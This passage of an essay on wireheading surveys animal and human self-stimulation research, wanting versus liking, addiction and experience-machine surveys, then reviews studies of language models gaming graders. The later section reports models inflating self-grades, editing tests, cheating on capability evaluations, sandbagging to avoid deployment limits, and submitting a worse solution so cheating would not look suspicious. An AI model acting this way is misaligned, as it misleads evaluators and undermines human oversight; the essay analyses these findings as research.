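An electrode stimulates every kind of cell near its tip. Newer experiments use optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and switch them on with a laser through an optic fibre. This allows a mouse to stimulate its dopamine neurons and little else, which is about as close as an experiment has come to giving an animal control of its own reward signal. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice readily learned to press a lever for this stimulation and, unlike mice pressing for food, didn't slow down as they got more of it.

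Mice don't always choose laser stimulation of their dopamine neurons when they have another option. In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) trained mice on two levers. One produced a drop of a tasty fat solution, and the other produced two short bursts of stimulation. The mice weren't hungry, and they had sampled both rewards hundreds of times before they could choose between them. Other groups chose between fat and either 30 bursts of stimulation or an infusion of cocaine. In a further group, the 30-burst stimulation carried a risk of a mild foot shock.

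| Alternative to the fat | Mice | Mostly chose fat | No clear preference | Mostly chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stimulation | 68 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Long stimulation | 27 | 22% | – | 78% |
| High dose of cocaine | 49 | 45% | – | 55% |
| Long stimulation with risk of shock | 27 | 67% | – | 33% |

The results for long stimulation give some support to the claim that reward-driven systems prefer wireheading. Most mice preferred the stimulation to good food when it carried no penalty, including all 27 in the last row before the shocks began. But more than a fifth of the mice in the second row preferred the fat, even though they had already experienced the laser.

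The researchers also measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system. In trained mice, the short stimulation released far more dopamine on delivery than the fat did, yet twice as many mice preferred the fat. Dopamine on delivery was about the same in mice that liked the stimulation and mice that didn't. Each reward had a cue, a light or sound that came on before the lever appeared, and how much dopamine a mouse released at each cue predicted which reward it chose.

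These mice may not have turned down the larger reward. Dopamine seems to behave more like a reward prediction error than like reward, so a fully expected drop of fat can release little dopamine and still be rewarding. The response to the cue is probably closer to a value function. If so, the mice followed their learned values, and the same stimulation produced different values in different mice.

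A well-known theory of addiction predicts that mice should eventually prefer this kind of stimulation to the fat. If the laser produces a prediction error of 1 every time, however well the mouse expects it, and the learning rate is 0.01, then 500 trials add 5 to the value of the laser's cue, and it can keep rising, whereas the value of the cue for a drop of fat worth 1 can't go above 1. Pascoli and colleagues tested this by giving 29 mice more than 500 further trials over four weeks. The response to the laser's cue didn't grow, and mice with no clear preference moved slightly toward the fat. The test used the short stimulation, so it doesn't show that stronger stimulation would be equally harmless, but it suggests that a brain can receive an artificial reward signal repeatedly without valuing it more and more.

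### Why some mice stop

In other experiments, the mice had no alternative to the laser, and the researchers tested which of them would accept pain to keep it. Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) describes a University of Geneva study of genetically identical mice in which 40% quickly stopped pressing once stimulation came with a weak shock, while 60% continued. In the same laboratory's 2026 experiments, 52 of 124 mice continued.

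A mouse that stops may simply find that the stimulation isn't worth the shock, as a smoker may give up when cigarettes get expensive. Whether a mouse continues also depends on the alternatives. In the 2026 experiments, between 10 and 15% of the mice that persevered chose fat over punished stimulation when offered both, so some of the mice that looked compulsive had lacked an option they preferred.

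The mice that stopped seem to have known as much as those that continued, since all of them had felt the stimulation many times and had been shocked. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that both groups would work equally hard for one more unpunished stimulation and were equally sensitive to heat. But in the resistant mice, which continued despite the shocks, the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps animals respond to threats, was less active when shocks came with the laser. When the researchers suppressed this area with a drug, the number of resistant mice in a group of 20 rose from 6 to 16. The drug didn't change how rewarding the laser was without shocks.

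The Geneva researchers could also change a mouse's choice without teaching it anything new about the laser. They identified a connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, to the dorsal striatum, which is involved in habits. Strengthening this connection made a mouse that had stopped pressing do so compulsively, and reducing its activity made a compulsive mouse stop.

If the two groups differ in information at all, the mice that kept choosing the laser are probably the ones that lack it, which is the opposite of what the four-step argument needs. In Pascoli and colleagues' experiments, mice that switched to fat under the threat of shock showed a smaller dopamine response to the laser's cue than before, so their values had apparently taken the shock into account. In mice that stuck with the laser, the response stayed high. Yang and colleagues suspect that these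 resistant mice are more habitual from the start, since they took more stimulation even before the shocks began. In this they resemble the overtrained rats that worked for spoiled food. These studies didn't measure the mice's intelligence, however, so we can't infer from them whether a smarter mouse would be more or less likely to stop.

### Patients with electrodes

The psychiatrist Robert Heath began putting electrodes into patients' brains at Tulane University in the 1950s. His paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two men who could stimulate several sites in their own brains by pressing buttons. One had narcolepsy, which made him fall asleep suddenly, and he used the stimulation partly to stay awake. He preferred the button for his septal area and said it felt as if he were building up to an orgasm. He explained that he pressed it, sometimes frantically,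 to try to reach orgasm, but he never did.

The other man, who had epilepsy, pressed one button most often even though he found another more pleasant, so counting presses alone would have misidentified his favourite site. The button he pressed most stimulated a site in the thalamus, a relay area deep in the brain, and made him feel he was about to recall a memory. He kept pressing to bring the memory into focus, but it never came, and this frustrated him.

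Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19. In reports from 1972, Heath wrote that the man stimulated himself until he felt an almost overwhelming euphoria, and protested vigorously when the staff disconnected him. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, later doubted that the stimulation had been so pleasant. He noted that the reports describe B-19 wanting to press again and wanting sex, but don't record him saying that the current felt good. The reports are also hard to trust because Heath was using the stimulation to try to make a gay man heterosexual, and so had a strong reason to describe the effects as dramatic. Later writers have condemned the project.

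*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a clearer case. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and it also gave her erotic sensations, though no orgasm. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, tampered with the device to get a stronger current, and kept using it despite episodes of a racing heart. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

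The woman's case shows that someone can use a wire compulsively without approving of doing so. It doesn't show that people can want a wire without liking it at all, because she did experience pleasure. When she asked her family to take the stimulator away, she knew as much about it as when she demanded it back, and far more than someone who has only read about electrodes. A lack of information therefore can't explain her changes of mind.

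We can't infer from a handful of cases how most people would respond. All these patients were ill, their doctors chose the sites for medical reasons or out of curiosity, and some had something to gain besides pleasure, such as staying awake or relieving pain. Doctors are also more likely to publish a case of a patient who can't stop using the device than of one who stops easily.

### Wanting and liking

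Psychologists can measure wanting and liking separately in animals that can't describe their feelings. They measure wanting by how hard an animal works for something or how much of it the animal eats, and liking by counting its facial reactions to tastes. Rats and human babies lick their lips rhythmically when they taste sugar water and gape when they taste something bitter. Luke Muehlhauser explains in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) that these reactions change with the body's needs in much the same way as people's reports of pleasure. For example, hungry rats lick their lips more at sweet tastes than full rats do.

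Berridge, Venier and Robinson used this method in 1989 to test the idea that dopamine produces pleasure. They destroyed rats' dopamine neurons with a toxin, and the rats stopped eating. But when sugar solution was put into their mouths, the rats still licked their lips as normal rats do, which they should not have done if food had stopped giving them pleasure. They apparently still liked food but no longer wanted it.

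In experiments that Muehlhauser cites, raising dopamine levels made mice work harder for sweet food and made them harder to distract, but they showed no more signs of liking the food when they got it. He also reports that people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as anyone else, and that drugs that block dopamine reduce people's desire for more amphetamine or cocaine without reducing the pleasure of taking it.

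An experiment by Berridge and Valenstein in 1991 is closer to wireheading. They used hypothalamic electrodes of a kind that rats will press a lever to switch on, and that also make rats eat. The current made the rats eat more without seeming to make them enjoy food more. When the researchers put sugar solution into the rats' mouths, the rats showed no more liking for it with the current on than with it off, and if anything more disgust.

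Repeated drug use may widen the gap between wanting a drug and enjoying it. The 2026 review *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction* describes Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory, according to which repeated use makes the dopamine system more sensitive and strengthens the pull of anything associated with the drug. An addict could then want the drug more each year while enjoying it no more than before.

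Reactions to taste are a seriously limited measure of liking. Newborns with almost no higher brain, and rats whose forebrain researchers have disconnected, react in much the same way as healthy ones, so a rat may lick its lips without feeling anything we would call pleasure. Because a pulse of current has no taste, these reactions can show whether it makes a rat like sugar more, but not directly whether the rat likes the current. Still, by separating wanting from liking, which most people had assumed went together, the experiments undermine the inference from frantic pressing to great pleasure.

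Alexander relied on this research in *Are wireheads happy?*, where he warned that someone who pays a surgeon for a wire may not end up happy and may just really want to keep the current on. His summary gets the main point right but oversimplifies the science. He wrote that researchers at the University of Michigan had knocked out either system in rats without affecting the other. The 1989 experiment supports his claim about wanting. His claim about liking seems to come from a 2007 study by Smith and Berridge, since a passage he quotes matches what Berridge said about it at the time. In that study, injecting an opioid drug into one small part of the brain made rats both like sugar more and eat more. Blocking opioids in a second area cancelled the *extra* liking, but the rats still ate more. They kept their ordinary liking for food, although Alexander's version implies that they lost it. He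 also mentioned MRI scans, but the researchers had looked for a protein in the rats' brain tissue that shows which cells have been active.

Alexander's rule that dopamine drives wanting and opioids drive liking is also too simple. In most parts of the nucleus accumbens, opioid drugs make rats eat more without making them like the food more. His warning about the surgeon depends on where the wire goes. A wire that raised only dopamine might well produce desire without happiness, but a commenter on Muehlhauser's essay replied that a proper wirehead would have both systems stimulated.

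So how often an animal stimulates itself is better evidence of how much it wants the stimulation than of how much it enjoys it. We have evidence only from people about whether they approve of the stimulation, such as by judging on reflection that the wire is worth having, and in the best-documented case the patient kept changing their mind.

### Ability and addiction

Addictive drugs are the closest thing to wireheading that large numbers of people have tried. Lopez-Quintero and co-authors (2011) used a large American survey to estimate that about 68% of nicotine users, 23% of alcohol users, 21% of cocaine users and 9% of cannabis users would become dependent on that substance at some point. The cocaine figure is close to the estimate in Medical Xpress that about one person in five moves from controlled to compulsive drug use.

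These figures count against the simple claim that anyone who samples an artificial reward wants nothing else. However, most drugs are much weaker than an ideal wire. They also wear off, cost money and can lead to prison, so a person who stays in control may be avoiding the consequences, like a mouse that stops at the first shock. People who try cocaine also differ from people who don't, and the survey relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit. Oddly, nicotine ranks far above cocaine even though it produces no great euphoria. Cigarettes are legal and a smoker takes many small doses a day, which probably matters more than how good each dose feels.

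If only ignorance or stupidity kept people from artificial rewards, we might expect more intelligent people to seek them out more. One large study seems at first to support this. White and Batty (2012) followed nearly 8,000 people born in Britain in 1970 who had taken intelligence tests at the ages of five and ten. At 30, men who had scored in the top third at five were about one and a half times as likely as those in the bottom third to have recently used amphetamines or ecstasy, and women in the top third were about twice as likely to have used cannabis or cocaine. (These are ratios of odds, which somewhat exaggerate the difference in likelihood.)

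But using a drug in the past year is very different from giving up everything else for it. Gale and co-authors (2010) studied over a million Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test when they were called up for military service. Those with lower scores were more likely to be admitted to hospital later for problems with alcohol or other drugs. Together, the two studies suggest that more intelligent people are more willing to try drugs but less likely to develop serious problems with them.

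Neither result is strong evidence about wireheading. Clever children may be more curious, or may later go to universities where drugs are easy to find. People with low scores are more likely to be poor, and may end up in hospital because they have less help at home. Above all, the tests compare whole people, who already have foresight and knowledge of drugs, while the claim is about a part of the mind that has neither.

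Knowing the research on happiness doesn't seem to settle the choice between wanting and liking either. Two commenters on *Are wireheads happy?* had both read such research and chose differently. One concluded that the happiest life would have peaceful hobbies and few stressful goals, but said they would rather get what they wanted than what would make them happy. The other had read thousands of pages and reorganised their life around the findings, with long walks, friends and little interest in money, and was amazed that the same information had led two people in such different directions.

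### Would you plug in?

Surveys about hypothetical rewards usually use Nozick's experience machine, which would give people whatever experiences they want while they float in a tank. Most people say they would refuse to enter. When Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, 77% said they wouldn't enter and 13% said they would. Philosophers have presumably thought about the question longer than most people, so this is some evidence against the idea that reflection makes people want to enter the machine. But most of them learned about it as an argument against the view that only pleasure matters, which may have influenced their answers.

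People may also refuse because they are attached to the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could choose to leave. If people cared most about contact with reality, nearly everyone should leave. But 46% chose to stay when De Brigard said nothing about their real life, half when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 87% when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

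Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the attachment altogether. More than four in five of his participants refused the machine in Nozick's version. He asked others to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in such a machine without knowing it, so that neither option was the familiar one. Slightly more than half chose the machine. Much of the usual refusal therefore seems to come from a preference for the familiar, or from people's fears about their own case. But nearly half still chose reality for the stranger, which a dislike of change can't easily explain. People may also be readier to choose pleasure for a stranger because they don't know what else he cares about.

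These machines are imperfect stand-ins for a wire because they provide friends, adventures and apparent achievements, not just a reward signal. Muehlhauser uses a closer version, in which neuroscientists give you the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of a very long life and send you into deep space so that nobody can interfere. He says most people turn it down, but gives no figures. One commenter wanted a simulated world instead and would probably have accepted that, though the thought of being cut off from everyone else bothered them.

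Another commenter thought that what people say they would do is almost worthless, and that the streets would be empty if the machine existed and were easy to get. The hold that some video games have on their players makes this somewhat plausible. But trying the machine once could change what people value, so even if the commenter is right about what people would do, that doesn't show that those who refuse in a survey are wrong about what they value now.

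## What language models do when they can alter their own score

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain in detail what a reward signal is, whereas the rats and mice that pressed for stimulation did not know what one was. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, so they are the closest thing we have to the system in the four-step argument, which is shaped by reward and smart enough to know it. If the argument is right, the models should increasingly pursue the reward signal itself as they grow more capable.

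During training, the reward usually comes from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's output. For a programming task, the grader might run tests on the model's code and give a reward of 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If the task is too hard, one model might find the expected answers in a file and write code that prints them, which exploits a flaw in the task but leaves the grader unchanged. Another might edit the tests so that any code passes, which alters the scoring process. Both methods are reward hacking and get a reward of 1.

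Neither model necessarily values reward for its own sake. Each might want to give its user a finished program, or might have picked up a habit of making error messages go away. To find out whether a model values reward itself, researchers would have to separate the reward from whatever usually comes with it, as psychologists did when they spoiled the rats' food, and see which the model pursued.

Calling a model's behavior "cheating" doesn't establish its motive either, because the model may have made an honest mistake. NIST, the US standards agency, judges whether a model has cheated on a test by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model understood that intention. This suits NIST's purpose, since a test no longer measures a skill if a model can pass without it.

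### Models that grade their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, direct control of their reward. They trained the models on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each task had an outside measure of accuracy. For summaries, this was ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

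The researchers compared three conditions. Grade inflation here means the model's average grade for itself minus its average accuracy.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside measure | – |
| Honest | Yes | Outside measure | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

Inflated grades therefore counted toward the reward only in the Selfgrade condition. In that condition, Llama's reward for summaries climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. But the models also overrated their summaries in the Honest condition, where doing so didn't raise their reward, so only about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation seems to come from the link between grade and reward.

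Africa and Ting had predicted the inflation with a short proof. The proof assumes that one action is always available and always brings the maximum reward of 1, while honest work brings at most some smaller amount. A model that chooses honest work therefore gives up at least the difference, whatever the discount factor. If honest work is worth 0.2, for example, the model gives up 0.8 by working instead of awarding itself the maximum.

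The proof identifies the best policy for earning reward, but not how the models came to follow it. The training method was model-free. It compares each reward with a running average of earlier ones and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever beat the average. If the average is 0.6 and the model happens to give itself 0.9, the difference of 0.3 makes the high grade more likely in future, while a grade of 0.4 gives a difference of −0.2 and becomes less likely. Grades will rise this way even if the model doesn't represent them as its reward, much as a rat can come to press a pedal that it first stepped on by accident.

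The models also had no other reward to give up when they inflated their grades, because in the Selfgrade condition a good answer earned no more than a bad one with the same grade. Mistral still got 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add together, but correct sums earned no reward in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do much of the arithmetic and nothing in its training made it stop.

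Inflation was far lower for film reviews, at about 0.20, than for summaries. Africa and Ting's explanation is that a model is more likely to choose a guaranteed payoff when it can't easily tell how good its answer is. This may be right, but the figure also depends on how well the model does the task. A model that judged 80% of reviews correctly and always gave itself full marks would show inflation of 0.20, the highest possible at that accuracy.

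### What training on hacks leads to

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has studied models that could interfere with their scoring in less obvious ways. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues investigated whether language models would modify their own reward mechanism. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what else a model learns when training rewards it for hacking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite both papers in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) for the worry that a reward-seeking model might eventually try to seize the reward process.

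They also report that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more in situations unlike the ones they trained on. This could mean the model has learned to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task, as Højmark and colleagues explain it. But a model that had learned only to pursue reward would have no reason to misbehave where misbehaviour isn't rewarded, so it may have learned something broader, such as that rules don't apply to it.

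In a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, trainers tell the model that the hack is acceptable in this setting, so that their instructions no longer conflict with what they reward. The model can then perform the same hack for the same reward and misbehave less elsewhere. This suggests that what a model learns to pursue depends on both the reward and how the model interpreted its behavior when it was rewarded.

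### Cheating on tests of ability

By 2026, cheating could make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software.

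METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

These figures show how much a capable model can gain by exploiting a test, but not why it does so. METR thinks the wording of the prompts also affects how often models cheat. METR tested a finished model, so a high score presumably didn't change anything in it. The model may have expected a reward to depend on the result, or it may have had another reason to pass. It may also have carried over a habit from training, like the overtrained rats that kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

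In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing answers. An interest in the scorer is more closely related to reward than an interest in the answers, but it doesn't show that the agents valued the score itself. Anyone who wants to pass an exam has a reason to find out how it is marked, whether they care about the mark, the qualification or their parents' approval.

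METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice tendencies that were more dangerous. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating therefore wouldn't show by itself that models were less inclined to pursue high scores.

### Thinking about the grader

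Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers some evidence about their motives. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined part of the training of its o3 model, before any safety training, for "metagaming", which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming became more common during this period in tests of both ability and good behaviour. In the tests of good behaviour, the share of samples in which the model remarked that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

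In one test, the model's metagaming increased steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't just thinking more about everything. It also searched more often for a grader that it assumed was there. But successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this part of training, so a model can think a lot about its grader without learning to exploit it.

One of OpenAI's tests is evidence against the idea that models simply want high scores. The model was given questions to answer and learned that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its developers from deploying it. The rate of deliberately doing badly, which the test counts as misaligned behaviour, rose from 1.7% late in this training to 10.8% in the finished o3. OpenAI thinks the model was at least partly trying to avoid the restrictions. A model that only wanted the highest score on the test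 would have answered as well as it could, unless it had decided that it was really being graded on something else.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several motives of this kind. A model might want high reward on its current task, reinforcement of each action it takes, or deployment whether or not it gets a reward. An observer could easily confuse these motives during training, because acting on any of them may earn reward.

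*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test of models from the same training run. The researchers told the models to give one kind of number, but included a hint that the grading favoured an odd number. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from late in the run followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the finished o3. The late checkpoint even decoded a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so was misaligned. When the researchers warned that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, it sometimes concluded that they were bluffing.

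A commenter argued that only something close to a pure reward-seeker would reveal its misbehaviour so easily, because a model with long-term plans would hide it. One of the researchers disagreed. Safety training hadn't started, so the model had little reason to think that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. A model with a hidden long-term aim might also have learned to pursue reward directly because that worked so well in training. The researcher thought nobody could tell which kind of model it was. This seems right, at least from what the model wrote.

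Models may also keep track of the grader without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that reasoning about being graded is significant and that the model doesn't always put it into words. Anthropic found that awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment. Højmark and colleagues add that when Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. So the representation helps produce the behaviour. But a model could use its knowledge of the grader to pursue many different aims, since reward in training can be useful for most of them.

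### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure how much a model's beliefs about its grader control what it does. A model that follows its users behaves like one that follows its grader when the users and the grader favour the same output. The researchers therefore trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts and memos, in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy then used single quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. They call this sensitivity to the grader "reward-seeking".

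An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. To check the new version, the researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right party in most tests. The main exception was the copy trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four tests.

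They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's training, again before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

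In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and in the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty |
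|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap widened from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before training on any of the documents, so the larger change came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's behaviour depended more on what it believed the grader would reward. But the model did what it thought the grader liked and didn't try to change the grader, and in the promise test the dishonest choice also completed the task. The result therefore falls short of what Turner said would prove him wrong. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. They also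 studied only one production training run, mostly with short programming tasks.

### Capability and training history

Later checkpoints are usually both more capable and more attentive to the grader, but the same training produced both changes, so the correlation doesn't show that intelligence leads a system to pursue its reward. Separating the effect of intelligence from that of training would require comparing models of similar ability with different histories of reward.

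Two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, come close to this. Redwood trained the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model followed the grader on one point of coding style. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to edit a test file probably didn't make either model much more intelligent. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

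Safety training can reduce metagaming and misaligned actions. In the test that tempted o3 to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the finished model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The finished model was presumably no less capable. In a test with an impossible programming task, though, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the improvement in the falsification test came from better motives or from the model no longer writing down its thoughts about oversight.

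Comparisons between released models don't show a steady trend either. GPT-5.6 Sol had METR's highest rate of detected cheating. But *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did at least as well as the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on all six measures of its conduct in coding tasks. It also lists two cases in which Mythos Preview hacked a scoring system to make it always return perfect scores.

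Højmark and colleagues describe another case, in which Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers without permission and then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple score-maximiser would have taken the perfect score. One that planned further ahead might give up a few points to avoid losing them all, but so might a model whose only aim was to avoid getting into trouble. Greater ability gave the model more ways to reach a high score and to hide how it got there, but we can't infer from either why it sought the score.

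### Why these models are an imperfect test

Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it written by people, before using reinforcement learning. Unlike a rat, the model can therefore imitate people with many different aims before it receives any reward. If it refuses to tamper with a grader, it may be imitating a person with scruples, and if it does tamper, it may be imitating a cheat.

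The training text also includes a lot about reward hacking, wireheading and machines that seize their own reward buttons. A model that writes about maximising its reward may be repeating how people describe AI, or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. The experiments with invented documents show that training on documents can change what a model does. About 4,600 documents for each party were enough to shift the model's coding style, although they described only each party's preferences and never showed a model acting on them.

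In training, the reward is a number that a separate program uses to adjust the model, and the model usually never sees it. These adjustments normally stop once the developers release the model. A released model that altered a grader would get a higher score but no reward in this sense, so it couldn't learn to seek tampering as a rat learns to seek electrical stimulation of its brain.

A better test would give a capable model that was still learning a choice between raising its reward signal and doing a task it already valued. Africa and Ting's models were still learning and could set their own reward, but they were small and had no reason to prefer honest work. The o3 checkpoints could reason at length about graders and had a real choice, but they could influence the grader only by pleasing it.

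## Whether there is a flaw in wireheading for a smarter mind to see

A mind that understood wireheading and turned it down might have noticed something wrong with it, or it might want other things. People describe both as seeing the flaw in wireheading. To tell them apart, we need to know what standard wireheading fails to meet.

### Three complaints about the wire

One objection to wireheading is that the reward may end early, as with the wire that kills its user after three days, and so add up to less than a steady supply of cookies would give. Another is that the wire may produce craving without pleasure, since wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems in the brain. A third is that wireheads abandon whatever they valued outside their own heads, such as their children or their work.

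If a mind wants as much reward as possible, picking the lethal wire is a mistake by its own standard, because an early death ends the reward. Greater intelligence can help it see this. A commenter on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* illustrated this kind of error with a hungry rat separated from its food by an electrified floor. Suppose crossing the floor causes 5 units of pain, and hunger causes 1 unit in the first hour, 2 in the second and so on. A fairly stupid rat waits until its hunger hurts as much as the floor would, so it endures 10 units of hunger over four hours and then has to cross anyway. A smarter rat with the same desire for less pain realises that it will have to cross eventually, so it crosses immediately and suffers less.

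Choosing wireheading that produces craving without pleasure is also a mistake, but only for someone who expected pleasure. The reward signal need not be pleasant, so a subsystem that wanted only the signal would have no reason to mind the lack of pleasure. This flaw could deter the dieter but not the part of her that the four-step argument describes.

Abandoning one's children is different because it may not involve a mistake that a smarter mind could see. A parent and a pure reward-maximiser can both know that wireheading would leave the children without a parent, but this is a reason not to wirehead only for a mind that already cares about the children.

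Some objections combine a fact with a value. In a LessWrong discussion in 2011, one commenter pointed out that a really thorough wire would make him delight in knowledge, charm and athletic ability that he didn't have. He accepted that the semblance of pleasure is pleasure, but denied that this was true of power. A smarter mind could tell real charm from imaginary charm, but it wouldn't care which it had if it wanted only the delight. Another commenter objected to a simulated life because it involved memory loss and cut people off from each other, but would have entered with hardly any misgivings if both problems were fixed. Better engineering could remove those objections, but not the objection of a parent who wants to bring up their actual children.

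### A case for the wire

A LessWrong member had started that discussion in June 2011 by asking why anyone would refuse wireheading, by which they meant a procedure that finds all of the brain's reward circuits and stimulates them directly, like a vastly better heroin. The poster had collected every argument against wireheading they could find, and thought most of them assumed their own conclusion or relied on intuitions they didn't share.

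The poster doubted that people know what they mean when they say they value something, and compared them to someone who attributes a funny feeling to the Holy Ghost when it might be indigestion. In the poster's view, people predict which actions will feel rewarding, then mistake their feelings about a future state of the world for caring about that state. If the poster got something they had wanted and it didn't feel rewarding, they would conclude that they had predicted badly, not that they valued the thing for its own sake.

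The poster also argued that evolution built human minds on reinforcement. They thought a reinforcement-based mind should always wirehead if it can, so our reluctance needs an explanation. The brain might perform an additional, complex calculation about the outside world, but the poster saw no evidence for that and found it simpler to suppose that people misread their own motives or say what makes a good impression, since we already know that they do both. The poster had also noticed their own intentions appearing before any reason for them.

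The poster suggested in this discussion that the unconscious parts of the mind might favour wireheading if they were smarter, but didn't endorse it. The poster found wireheading about as attractive as a complicated universe full of interesting lives, and much easier to achieve, but worried that its elegance might be hiding a flaw.

The additional calculation is less far-fetched than the poster thought. Rats that stop pressing a lever for spoiled food already keep track of a particular outcome and what it is now worth to them. This shows that a brain can learn from reward and also evaluate outcomes, though it doesn't show that the rats care about anything beyond how the food will taste. The poster's doubts about introspection are harder to answer, but if people invent reasons for what they do, someone who looks inward and finds only a desire for reward may have invented that too.

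One reply imagined a machine that wants paperclips and can either build a factory that will make 1,000 of them or alter its own records to show a trillion. It predicts that altering the records would produce no paperclips, so it builds the factory. The machine uses an internal estimate of how many paperclips each choice would produce, but it doesn't value the estimate itself. The commenter added that any mind is a tiny part of the world, so most possible minds would care about things outside themselves, and we would need evidence to think that humans are an exception. The poster answered that human minds aren't a random sample of possible minds, because evolution built them on reinforcement. This is a good answer to the argument about most possible minds, but it doesn't affect the point that a mind can use an estimate without valuing it.

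Another commenter parodied the original post by replacing wireheading with torture and demanding a good argument against permanent agony. The parody suggests that we can refuse some things without a further reason. The poster could reply that pain is the reason for refusing torture, and that nothing similar counts against wireheading. The two sides disagree about that second claim.

### Being wrong about what you want

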